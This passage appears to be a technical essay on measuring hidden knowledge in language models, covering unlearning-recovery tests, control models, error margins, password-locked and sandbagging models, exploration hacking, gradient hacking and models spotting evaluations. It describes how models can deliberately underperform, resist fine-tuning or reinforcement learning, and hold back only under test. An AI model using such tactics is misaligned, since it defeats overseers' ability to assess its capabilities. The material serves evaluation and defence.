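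Neither study fine-tuned the models to see whether they would then produce the missing facts, but both suggest that multiple-choice tests reveal more of a model's knowledge than tests in which it writes its own answer. In *Inside-Out*, asking a model whether a proposed answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would write that answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. The figures of 12% and 1% for PaLM may therefore be too pessimistic for a test like WMDP, which includes the correct answer among the options.

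Reasoning before answering also helped. With it, models built to reason this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Fine-tuning such a model on single-letter answers may train it to skip that reasoning, and the fine-tuned model could then score lower than the original does when it reasons first.

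## Testing whether a gain was recovered or taught

A tester can separate recovered facts from taught ones by training the model only on independent facts, which give no help with the test.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this idea to test whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on the others. Earlier researchers had often retrained the model on the same facts they tested and measured how quickly it regained them. But that training also teaches the facts, and nobody knows how quickly a model that had really lost them would learn them again.

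### What it means for a fact to be gone

Their definition starts from a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's weights after its original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely years, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The definition compares our world with one in which the organization dates from 1949 and the training text gives that year. If unlearning worked, the final weights would be the same in both worlds, apart from random variation in training, and someone who examined them could guess the year no better than chance.

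Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because we have only one world to observe. Deeb and Roger therefore use accuracy on the test facts as evidence. On four-option questions with the correct letter placed at random, an accuracy of a requires, on average, at least

2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits of information about each answer, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). (This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.) An accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.64 of the 2 bits in each answer, and an accuracy of 31% requires only about 0.01. If the training questions contain none of this information and nobody could guess the answers, it must have been in the weights.

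Low accuracy is weaker evidence, since the retraining may have failed to reach a fact that is still there.

### The steps of the test

A version of the test for any model, unlearned or not, has seven steps:

1. Collect questions about independent facts.
2. Remove duplicates and questions that depend on the same fact.
3. Split the rest at random into a training set, a small selection set and a test set.
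4. Fine-tune the model on the training set with several learning rates, saving a copy after each pass.
5. Use the selection set to choose the best copy.
6. Score that copy once on the test set.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with a control model that lacks the facts.

Deeb and Roger's version had no separate selection set, and they ran a control model on only one of their four datasets:

| Dataset | What the questions ask | Why the training facts should not help |
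|---|---|---|
| Years | When a major event of the 20th century happened | The events are separate |
| MMLU | Exam questions | The training and test questions come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions |
| Random Birthdays | When an invented person was born | A program chose the names and years at random |

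The researchers divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. They sorted MMLU's subjects into ten categories and used four for training, one for testing and five to check that unlearning had not damaged the model's other knowledge.

Removing overlapping questions from WMDP left Deeb and Roger with 785 of its 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Some WMDP questions apply the same skill to slightly different material, and others ask for the same fact in different words. Deeb and Roger removed the first kind by searching for telltale phrases. To find the second, they used a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, set it to reject anything moderately similar, and checked some of the closest remaining pairs by hand. Most of the questions they discarded didn't really overlap with any other, but discarding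 too many only shrinks the dataset, whereas missing an overlap can make taught facts look like recovered ones.

Even a few duplicate names can change the result. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed some names more than once, with different birthdays, and retraining appeared to recover the birthdays after every unlearning method. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays after two of the three methods.

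A test set of 157 questions is also small, so at a score of 70% the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Deeb and Roger ran the test twice with different parts held out, and estimated their margin at no more than 5.5 points. A tester who can run five rounds of training could hold out a different fifth of the questions each time. Each of the 785 questions would then be tested once, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

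### What came back after unlearning

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts the model should forget while keeping it low on other text. RMU, which Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, disrupts the network's internal activity on prompts about the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers. Deeb and Roger's main results cover only unlearning that lowered accuracy on other material by 5% or less, since unlearning is of little use if it also destroys the model's other knowledge.

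On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original Llama achieved after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge was already in the weights before retraining.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained original is a good choice because if the 628 training questions taught the answer format or gave away a few test answers, they would have done so for both models.

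Deeb and Roger strengthened the RMU unlearning on the Years questions until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but the score after retraining remained high. The unlearned model was not simply avoiding one format, because the unlearning had used ordinary sentences while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

Retraining worked best when the model learned to predict the whole question and both the letter and text of the answer. This teaches the model more about the training facts than the letter alone would. The extra learning does no harm when the facts are independent, because knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help date a king's coronation.

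### Birthdays no model could know

As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays in the Random Birthdays dataset. The highest accuracy they could get on the test birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% from guessing. Training on 628 birthdays therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the other 157.

Deeb and Roger also used birthdays to build a harder case, in which an unlearned model hides individual facts while still stating others of the same kind. If a model instead hid a whole subject, training on part of that subject could easily undo the hiding. The researchers first taught Llama a set of random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then left those layers unchanged and trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep stating the rest.

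Hiding the birthdays took many attempts. In the best version, the model scored 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to hide and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised its score on the remaining hidden ones to 83%, about the same as its score on the birthdays that were never hidden. Given the control result, very little of that rise can have come from teaching. Deeb and Roger are unsure how well the result would carry over to more natural cases of hidden knowledge.

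### What counts as 88% recovery

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Suppose these are 61.6% and 70%. The recovery rate is then 88%, but both scores include lucky guesses. Subtracting the 25% that guessing alone would give leaves

(61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 81%

which estimates the share of the original model's knowledge that came back. The raw rate can't fall anywhere near zero, because an unlearned model that knew nothing would still score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%.

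This affects how to interpret another of Deeb and Roger's results. They taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning, applied each unlearning method, and retrained it. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, as one would expect, blind guessing would give a rate of about 25%, and the control model's 31.2% would give a rate only slightly above 31%. A rate just under 35% is therefore close to no recovery.

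Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly than facts from pretraining and are easier to remove. If so, a tester who tests an unlearning method on invented facts may overestimate how well it removes real ones.

Later papers use the word "recovery" for other quantities. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) follows Deeb and Roger's test but reports the difference between the scores before and after retraining. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, divide the gain by the gap between the locked and honest scores. If the unlearned model in the example had scored 30% before retraining, and 70% counts as the honest score, the measures would compare like this:

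| Measure | Used by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | Deeb and Roger | 61.6/70 | 88% |
| Ratio with guessing subtracted | | (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25) | 81% |
| Share of the gap | Tan and colleagues | (61.6 − 30)/(70 − 30) | 79% |
| Difference | *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* | 61.6 − 30 | 31.6 points |

The difference between a model's scores before and after retraining is easy to misread. A model that rises from 45% to 62% gains 17 points and one that rises from 30% to 62% gains 32, but both end up with the same amount of accessible knowledge. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on unseen questions after retraining, and compares unlearning methods at points where the models had nearly the same score before retraining.

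The share of the gap recovered can mislead when the locked model scores below chance. A model that has learned to avoid the right answer might score 5% when locked and 92% when unlocked. If disrupting the lock only made the model guess at random, it would score 25% and appear to have recovered 23% of its hidden performance.

### Choosing the settings without the test questions

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out hidden knowledge if the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, or other settings are poorly chosen. When Deeb and Roger tested a technique designed to make a model resist fine-tuning, they had to search through many more settings before the model's score recovered. A tester therefore has to try a range of settings, but should not use the test questions to choose among them.

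Deeb and Roger used the test questions to choose both the training pass and the learning rate. For each of six learning rates, they scored the model after each of six passes and kept the best pass. They then averaged the two runs at each learning rate and kept the best learning rate. This procedure would inflate the score of even a model that knows nothing. A blind guesser's scores on 157 questions average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of six such scores averages about 29.4%. Averaging two runs and then picking the best of six learning rates raises this to about 31.4%.

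That is almost exactly the control model's best score. The calculation treats all the scores as independent, but scores from successive passes are not, so the real effect was probably smaller. Still, if Deeb and Roger searched the same way with the control model, much of its apparent 6-point gain could be luck, and training on birthdays may have taught it even less than that suggests.

Taking the best of many scores distorts the recovery rate less, because both models in the ratio had the same advantage. It distorts a comparison between a fine-tuned score and a default score more, because only the fine-tuned score is the best of many. An upper bound then errs high, which is the safe direction, but some of the apparent gains are neither recovered nor taught.

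Later studies have kept the questions used to develop their methods separate from those used for testing. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned every method on 400 MMLU questions that they left out of the final test. Tan and colleagues used 40 questions to measure the difference between honest and locked behavior, another 20 to choose where to intervene, and different ones for the test. Official guidance supports this practice. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and care to avoid leaks between training and test data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and the US, warns that testers can misjudge a model by "overfitting" their elicitation as well as by doing too little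 of it. It asks testers to record each change and its effect on the results.

### Questions that leak without sharing a fact

Independent facts are not quite enough, because the questions about them can still have something in common. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* using TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have known any of the answers, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

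Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the benchmark. Machine-written questions could easily have these. For example, the correct option might tend to be the longest, or the invented authors might tend to win the same sort of prize. A model that picks up such a pattern does better on unseen questions without knowing anything about the people in them. How the tester splits the questions also matters, because one fact about a person can hint at another. If a tester assigned 500 of the 2,000 questions at random, about 94% of the invented authors would have at least one question in the training set.

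So a gain on unseen questions does not by itself prove recovery. The control model measures this kind of leak, but its result for birthdays doesn't apply to other questions. Deeb and Roger had no such control for Years, MMLU or WMDP-Deduped, since Llama's pretraining data already included many of those facts. But only a very large leak could explain their result. In the example with scores of 61.6% and 70%, a model with no knowledge of the facts would have to reach 61.6% from patterns alone. That is hard to believe for MMLU, where the training and test questions came from different subjects.

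The size of the training set also helps show whether a gain was recovered or taught. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used RMU, an unlearning method, to lower a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, then trained it on five examples of material it was meant to keep. Its score rose to 62.4%, which restored 94% of the lost accuracy, and five unrelated examples can't have taught it the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information an elicitation method can add to the model, and publish that limit as an "injection budget".

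They also found that recovery can depend on how the tester determines the model's answer. When they took the letter with the highest probability, fine-tuning restored most of the original accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, it restored much less, especially after one of the two unlearning methods. A tester who scores only letters may therefore have recovered the model's ability to recognize the right option but not to state it. Reporting both scores would show this difference.

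### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 four-option test questions, with separate questions for training and for choosing the settings. The model scores 40% by default and 70% after fine-tuning. A control model of the same size that lacks the facts scores 25% by default and 30% after the same fine-tuning.

The guessing formula, k = (s − 0.25)/0.75, turns each score into an estimated share of answers known. The margin of error for a score s on n questions is

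1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the margin for a gain is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Dividing a margin by 0.75 gives the margin for knowledge.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, score | 40% ± 4.8 | 70% ± 4.5 | 30 ± 6.6 points |
| Tested model, knowledge | 20% ± 6.4 | 60% ± 6.0 | 40 ± 8.8 points |
| Control model, score | 25% ± 4.2 | 30% ± 4.5 | 5 ± 6.2 points |
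| Control model, knowledge | 0% ± 5.7 | 7% ± 6.0 | 7 ± 8.2 points |

(The margins for the gains are somewhat too wide, because each model answered the same questions both times.)

The tested model's gain is far too large to be due to chance. The control model's gain could be due to chance, but the tester should not treat it as zero.

The simplest way to allow for teaching is to subtract the control's gain. On that reckoning, 5 of the 30 points could be teaching, about a sixth of the gain, and stored knowledge alone would have produced a score of 65%. This probably subtracts too much, because fine-tuning can only teach a model facts that it doesn't already have. Suppose the tested model had stored a share k of the answers, and fine-tuning taught it the same share of the missing ones as it taught the control, which is 0.067. Then

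k + (1 − k) × 0.067 = 0.60

which gives k = 0.57 and a score of 68% from stored knowledge alone. Only about 2 points of the gain would then be teaching.

The control's gain is uncertain, however, and at the top of its margin of error would be about 11 points, more than a third of the tested model's gain. Subtracting all 11 would leave a score of 59% from stored knowledge, and the second method would leave 65%. If the developer's threshold is 60%, the best estimates are above it and only the most favourable estimate, 59%, is below. A cautious developer would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Adding test questions or averaging the results of several fine-tuning runs on the control would narrow the range.

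Subtracting the control's gain removes what fine-tuning taught but not any gain from learning the answer format, because the control has no relevant knowledge to express in that format. Most of the remaining 25 to 28 points is therefore recovered knowledge, but the model wasn't necessarily withholding it on purpose. In the UK auditing game, fine-tuning also improved the scores of models that weren't hiding anything.

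Finding a suitable control is often harder than the arithmetic. A much weaker model may lack the facts, but it may also learn less from the training questions, so using it as a control would underestimate how much the training taught the tested model. A tester can also write questions about invented facts in the same style as the real test and run the whole procedure on the tested model with them. Any gain on the unseen invented facts must come from patterns in the questions. This would not detect overlap between the real questions, so the tester would still need to search for duplicates. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning adds new facts slowly, so teaching is less likely to account for a large share of the gain when the training is brief.

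### Checking the result from inside the network

Fine-tuning shows a model correct answers and may change billions of weights, so even a good control leaves some doubt about whether it taught the model something new. A tester who can alter the network's internal activity can check this independently. An edit that is the same for every question can't contain a different answer for each one, so if it raises the score, the knowledge was already in the model. For example, if fine-tuning raises a score from 40% to 70% and such an edit raises it from 40% to 66%, only the remaining 4 points could be attributed to teaching.

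*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* comes closest to testing whether fine-tuning recovers hazardous knowledge or teaches it. Its edit copies a few internal values from honest answers. In models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, the edit recovered between 97% and 102% of the withheld performance on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, about the same as fine-tuning. A version derived from grade-school science still recovered about 90%. Grade-school science could not have supplied those answers, so nearly all of what fine-tuning brought out in these models must have been there already.

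Two controls support this reading. An edit of the same size in a random direction recovered almost nothing, so the gain did not come from simply disturbing the network. The real edit did not change the score of a model that was already answering honestly, so it was not adding ability either.

The check depends on having some honest behavior to copy. Here the researchers knew the password, so they could record the model's internal activity when the password was present. When they tried the check without it, recovery on WMDP fell to about 28%. That beat the random controls, but a model that had been avoiding the right answers could recover a similar share just by starting to guess.

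*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that does not need honest behavior. It uses 40 questions with correct answers to calculate a single list of numbers that, when added to the internal activity at one layer, pushes the model towards the right letter on all 40. They tested it on six locked models with grade-school science questions. Average accuracy on unseen questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models.

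This method uses correct answers, so it could in principle teach the model something, but very little. Forty four-option answers contain at most 80 bits of information, all of it about other questions. The edit to the Qwen model consists of 3,584 numbers, while the fine-tuning it was compared with adjusted about 10 million. In one case, a single answered question raised accuracy from 4% to 59%. The starting scores were far below the 25% expected from guessing, which also suggests that the models already knew many of the answers.

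Niyigaba and colleagues used a different kind of edit. They compared each model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was following an instruction to underperform, and looked for attention heads, small units within the attention mechanism, whose links to related heads had weakened most. They then switched those heads off. They chose the heads using MMLU questions, but the effect carried over to WMDP:

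| Model | Told to underperform | Selected heads off | Random heads off | After fine-tuning on four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 25% | 46% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 61% | 28% | 55% |

Switching off heads in Qwen improved performance more than fine-tuning did, so recovery can account for the whole fine-tuning gain. In Mistral, switching off heads recovered 21 of the 34 points that fine-tuning gained. The other 13 may also have been recovered rather than taught, because the edit may have removed only part of the underperformance. A successful edit therefore gives a minimum for how much fine-tuning recovered, but a failed edit shows very little.

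These edits fail mainly on circuit-broken models, whose locks span many layers. In their study of where sandbagging arises in the network, Tan and colleagues edited one layer at a time and restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs with other kinds of lock, with a median recovery of 96% of the gap. No single-layer edit worked on the circuit-broken models. *Reference-Grafting* reports 89% recovery from an edit to a circuit-broken model from earlier research when only the answer letter was scored. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when only coherent answers were counted.

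Tan and colleagues restored the full ability of their circuit-broken models with another method. They stored the traces that the password leaves in the attention mechanism and inserted them while the model answered questions without the password. The exact wording of the password hardly mattered. But the method needs a password to record, and a model that sandbags without being trained to may not have one.

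## Why a fine-tuned score can still be too low

A control model shows how much fine-tuning taught a model, but not how much of the model's knowledge fine-tuning failed to bring out. Suppose a model's stored knowledge would support a score of 80%, and fine-tuning raises its score from 40% to 65%. Even if the control gained nothing and the questions were perfectly independent, 65% would not be an upper bound. Overtraining can cause such a shortfall by damaging recall. So can training on the wrong tasks, which left Oak's hacking score unchanged. The shortfall can also come from the demonstrations, from how the model hides its knowledge, and possibly from the model's resistance to training.

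### Demonstrations from a weaker model

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models then scored higher than Llama 7B, but often far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on.

Training pushes a model to match the demonstrations, mistakes included, but the model can only copy mistakes it can predict. Suppose 10% of the answers in a training set of four-option questions are wrong, with the errors scattered at random. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 and each of the others about 0.03, so its first choice is still correct. If the demonstrator instead gets every question on one topic wrong in the same way, the model can lower the loss by learning the mistake. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that their models beat Llama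 7B because its errors were too hard to imitate in full.

Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions and its demonstrator could answer only 50%, all of which the model could also answer. If the model copies the demonstrator's errors on half of the 30% that only the model could answer, it will score 65%. More demonstrations from the same source won't help, because they contain the same kinds of error.

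This is mainly a problem for long tasks, which have no answer key to copy. A weak demonstrator may still be good enough for these tasks if the tester can discard its failures. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty programs when a certain cue appeared. They then fine-tuned it on only the good programs from a 4-billion-parameter model, and its score with the cue rose to match its score without it. Where no automatic check can pick out the good answers, people can partly make up for lower skill by taking more time. Redwood Research points out that a person could spend a week preparing an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes.

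### The Claude 3 evaluation

Greenblatt and colleagues thought the same problem weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3. By their account, an earlier Claude model supplied the demonstrations. If Claude 3 was stronger than that model, its fine-tuned score could have been well below its real ability.

They cite a separate evaluations report for this. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* does not mention such demonstrations in its account of the tests. It describes several rounds of testing on a lower-refusal version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family.

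The results on the card suggest that the tests missed some of what Opus can do. One of Anthropic's warning signs in biology was a 25% improvement over the previous model, Claude 2.1, on either of two question sets. Opus beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test without reaching that threshold, but did worse on experimental tests of biological design. On four other sets of science and medical questions, it scored lower on two and up to about 10% higher on the others. Anthropic took both patterns as signs that it might not have brought out everything the model could do.

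A threshold based on improvement over an earlier model is especially sensitive to weak demonstrations. If the demonstrations came from Claude 2.1 or a similar model, training on them could have moved Opus's score towards the one it had to exceed.

None of this shows that Claude 3 was dangerous. Anthropic also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on demonstrations, between people using the model and people using only internet search, and found what it believed was a minor gain in accuracy. It had also set its thresholds with a margin for imperfect elicitation. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an internal team wrote about possible under-elicitation alongside the evaluations report, and the company's board received the team's comments. In the same document, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that testing reveals every relevant capability.

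### Correct answers that do not suit the model

Correct demonstrations can still be hard for a model to learn from, and GPT-4's critiques of code seem to have been hard for the locked model. The hidden model's own critiques worked better, but a real tester can't collect those without knowing how to unlock the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises a related problem in models that reason before answering. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* examines this problem in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers let the model write its own reasoning about a programming problem, attached a program written by another model, GPT-4.1-nano, and trained only on the program. The program often didn't match the reasoning. In one case, gpt-oss-20b planned to use a precomputed table of prime factors, but the attached program used a different method. After this training,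 gpt-oss-20b did worse at olympiad mathematics, even when told to do its best.

To check the cause, the researchers removed the examples in which the program conflicted with the reasoning, and the damage almost disappeared. They also had the model reason at greater length, so that it spelled out its plans in more detail, and the damage grew.

The same conflict could arise on a knowledge test with one-letter answers. If a model reasons its way to B and the answer key lists C, training on C may teach it to ignore its reasoning. Removing such examples would be a poor remedy here, because a sandbagging model may deliberately reason its way to the wrong letter, and those are the examples that could correct it.

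Leaving the reasoning blank during training avoids the conflict, and the researchers consider this the most promising method they tried. But the model is then trained without reasoning and tested with it, and a scheming model could underperform only when it can reason. The experiments don't show how likely this is, because the researchers prompted the models to underperform, and the training worked largely by making them worse at following any prompt. A tester can at least score the fine-tuned model with and without reasoning, and compare both scores with the original model's best.

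### Facts hidden one at a time

Training a model on some facts helps it recall others only if the same obstacle was suppressing both. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, such as a different layer. Training would then remove the obstacles to recalling the training facts but leave the test facts suppressed.

Suppose a model scores 30% by default and would score 70% if it stated everything it had stored. If a shared habit accounts for half of that gap and separate obstacles account for the rest, fine-tuning might raise the score to 50% and no further. The tester would see a large gain followed by a flat curve, as they would if fine-tuning had brought out everything the model had stored.

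Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment is only partly reassuring. Retraining recovered birthdays that the model had learned to hide person by person, but the model learned to hide them all in a single round of training on the same layers, so it may have used one mechanism for a long list of names.

Strategic sandbagging seems unlikely to involve a separate obstacle for every fact, since a rule such as "answer questions on this subject badly" is much simpler. Ordinary poor recall is closer to a separate obstacle for each fact, as with the weakly known facts that PaLM still missed after fine-tuning. For tests of short factual answers, separately stored weaknesses are therefore a more serious concern than weak demonstrators.

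A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could also make the weights resist fine-tuning, a case that Greenblatt and colleagues did not study. Deeb and Roger tested one such technique, RepNoise, and a wider search of settings eventually brought accuracy up to that of the original model after fine-tuning. They also report that another technique, TAR, fails against methods that adjust only a small set of weights. A tester who suspects such a defence should therefore vary the method as well as the settings. If each fact is blocked by a separate obstacle, more training on other facts is unlikely to help, and examining the network's internal activity makes more sense, as *Inside-Out* did with a probe.

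### Models that can tell training from testing

Redwood Research suspects that developers may have accidentally made models better at recognising text the models did not write. Some users get around a model's refusals by inserting words into its reply, so that it appears to have already agreed to help. If developers train models to refuse anyway, the models may become better at noticing when words are not their own. A scheming model could use this ability to hold back only in the test.

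Testers can look for a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers and how well it writes them. This gap matters most for long outputs. On a short factual test, differences in the instructions or layout are a more likely cue.

Such a cue made a large difference in the gpt-oss-20b experiments. When the instruction to underperform at mathematics was present in both training and testing, fine-tuning on ordinary programs or pirate-style chat recovered much of the lost performance. When the instruction appeared only in the test, both methods failed. The researchers then trained the model on examples that answered a request for a bad program with a good one. This worked, but so did a comparison set that answered requests for pirate-style comments with programs that had none. The model had become less obedient, rather than learning to avoid sandbagging in particular.

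### Gradient hacking and plainer failures

According to Redwood Research, Evan Hubinger cites gradient hacking as the main reason supervised fine-tuning might not work. In gradient hacking, a model is set up to fail if training changes its goals. Training adjusts each weight by estimating how a tiny change to it would affect the loss if all the other weights stayed fixed, and gradient hacking exploits this.

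This plan works only as long as the model never actually fails in this way, because training would then probably remove whatever caused the failure. Redwood Research suggests that testers could disrupt the plan by adding noise to the weights or training only part of the network. But it would be hard to show in advance that a model can't carry out such a plan, because the model could also sandbag on a test for that ability.

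Simpler failures, such as having too few demonstrations, can occur even if the model isn't trying to hide what it knows. Redwood Research also suggests that future models may learn over weeks of work by updating an internal memory. If that ability arose as a by-product of training on shorter periods, developers might have no effective way to train it directly, and a model could easily conceal it. This concern applies to long projects and matters little when testing whether a model can recall a fact.

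The evidence so far favours giving more attention to ordinary failures than to gradient hacking, which remains a hypothesis. Researchers have repeatedly seen fine-tuning fall short because of poor demonstrations, badly chosen settings or mismatched tasks. For a short factual test, testers can guard against this by fine-tuning on increasing numbers of questions, such as 100, 200 and 400. If the score is still rising at 400, it is not yet an upper bound. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the score has reached one, because the curve would also be flat if each fact were hidden separately.

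Testers can also rehearse the whole procedure on models deliberately made to underperform in several different ways. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would do much to show that the method works regardless of how a model underperforms. But a rehearsal can only test for abilities that the testers already know how to bring out.

### Rewarding answers instead of demonstrating them

Reinforcement learning is the usual alternative when testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tried it on their locked models, rewarding only correct answers. In one method, expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, repeating the process 50 times. In another, the model wrote two answers to each problem and learned to prefer the better one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in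 programming and code criticism, but only when the locked model was good enough to begin with. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely found a good solution to reinforce.

A bad start is damaging because it leaves few correct answers to train on. If the model gets 10% of its answers right, a round of 640 attempts contains about 64 correct ones, enough to fill the training set. At 1% there are about 6, and the other 58 answers in the training set are wrong. At 0.1%, more than half of the rounds contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing useful from them.

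Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps when they combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations of middling quality. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes reinforcement learning on these models as reasonably but not extremely efficient in its use of examples. People can also suggest an approach that the model has not tried. Redwood Research sketches a more automated version in which one model proposes strategies, another checks whether the tested model carries them out competently, and a person writes replacement actions when the performance looks suspiciously poor.

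On a multiple-choice test, anyone who can grade the answers already has the answer key and can use it for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is therefore mainly useful for longer tasks. It also helps on multiple-choice tests when the model reasons before answering, because the key supplies the right letter but not the reasoning. Rewarding the final letter lets the model keep its own way of reasoning, and even random guesses will be right often enough for training to start.

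### Models trained to resist reinforcement learning

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could deliberately prevent this kind of training from working. They used a method that generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. When a model answers correctly with probability p, independently each time, the chance that a group of N answers contains both right and wrong ones is

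1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

A random guesser on a four-option test has p = 0.25, so a group of eight answers has a 90% chance of being useful. At p = 0.001, the chance is under 1%. The chance is zero for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, whether or not that answer is correct.

The researchers trained some models to give wrong answers to WMDP's biology questions, and others to choose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the subject. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 25% to over 50% in a model trained simply to give wrong answers, but did not raise it at all in a rule-following model. That model followed its rule only about 80% of the time, so a lack of variety in its answers may not fully explain why its accuracy didn't rise.

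In one experiment, researchers gave a model a mock search tool and trained it to underperform only when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whether or not the tag was present. The model improved on questions without the tag but got worse on questions with it.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the resistance. The researchers used 2,560 good demonstrations, half of them with the tag. After ten training steps, the model's accuracy on tagged biology questions had risen from 80% to 98%, matching a model that had gone through the reinforcement learning without ever learning to resist. On a separate virology test, accuracy took up to 60 steps to return to the original model's level. Because the model could use the search tool, these scores do not measure stored knowledge alone, but they show that supervised fine-tuning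 can succeed where reinforcement learning fails.

Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, because they had added the resistance through narrow fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning can often reverse. Testers also may not have complete demonstrations for the tasks that worry them most. The models reasoned openly about underperforming, and other models monitoring them could usually identify them.

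The researchers also looked for the same behaviour in leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When these models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about avoiding successful attempts. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when they got it from their instructions. Their ability to devise such plans was greater than their inclination to act on them.

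## Teaching facts a model never learned

Fine-tuning gives too low a score if the model resists training, but if the training supplies missing facts, it raises the score above what the model had learned before. This increase is an error if the developer keeps the weights private. If anyone can download the model and train it, the increase is part of the threat, because others could add the same facts.

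Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models. Developers made 253 of them, about one in five, by further training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. But with enough data, almost any capable model would score well on a test of facts, so how much further training a model needs to reach a high score is more informative than the score.

### A curve instead of one number

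For a downloadable model, the tester can train copies on increasing amounts of relevant material, give each copy the same test, and plot the scores against the amount of training. In this case, a tester imitating an adversary should include the tested facts in the material, because an adversary would look for them, and exclude only the test questions.

Here are invented scores for two models on a four-option test. Model A has stored most of the answers but withholds them, and Model B never learned them.

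| Training text (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 million | 66% | 31% |
| 10 million | 68% | 36% |
| 100 million | 71% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 78% | 74% |

If the developer's threshold is 60%, Model A crosses it below 1 million tokens and Model B only after more than 100 million. A tester who reported just the last row would make the two look almost equally dangerous. The first few rows matter most if the developer keeps the weights private, since they show what a little training brings out. If the developer publishes the weights, the row that matches the adversary's budget matters most.

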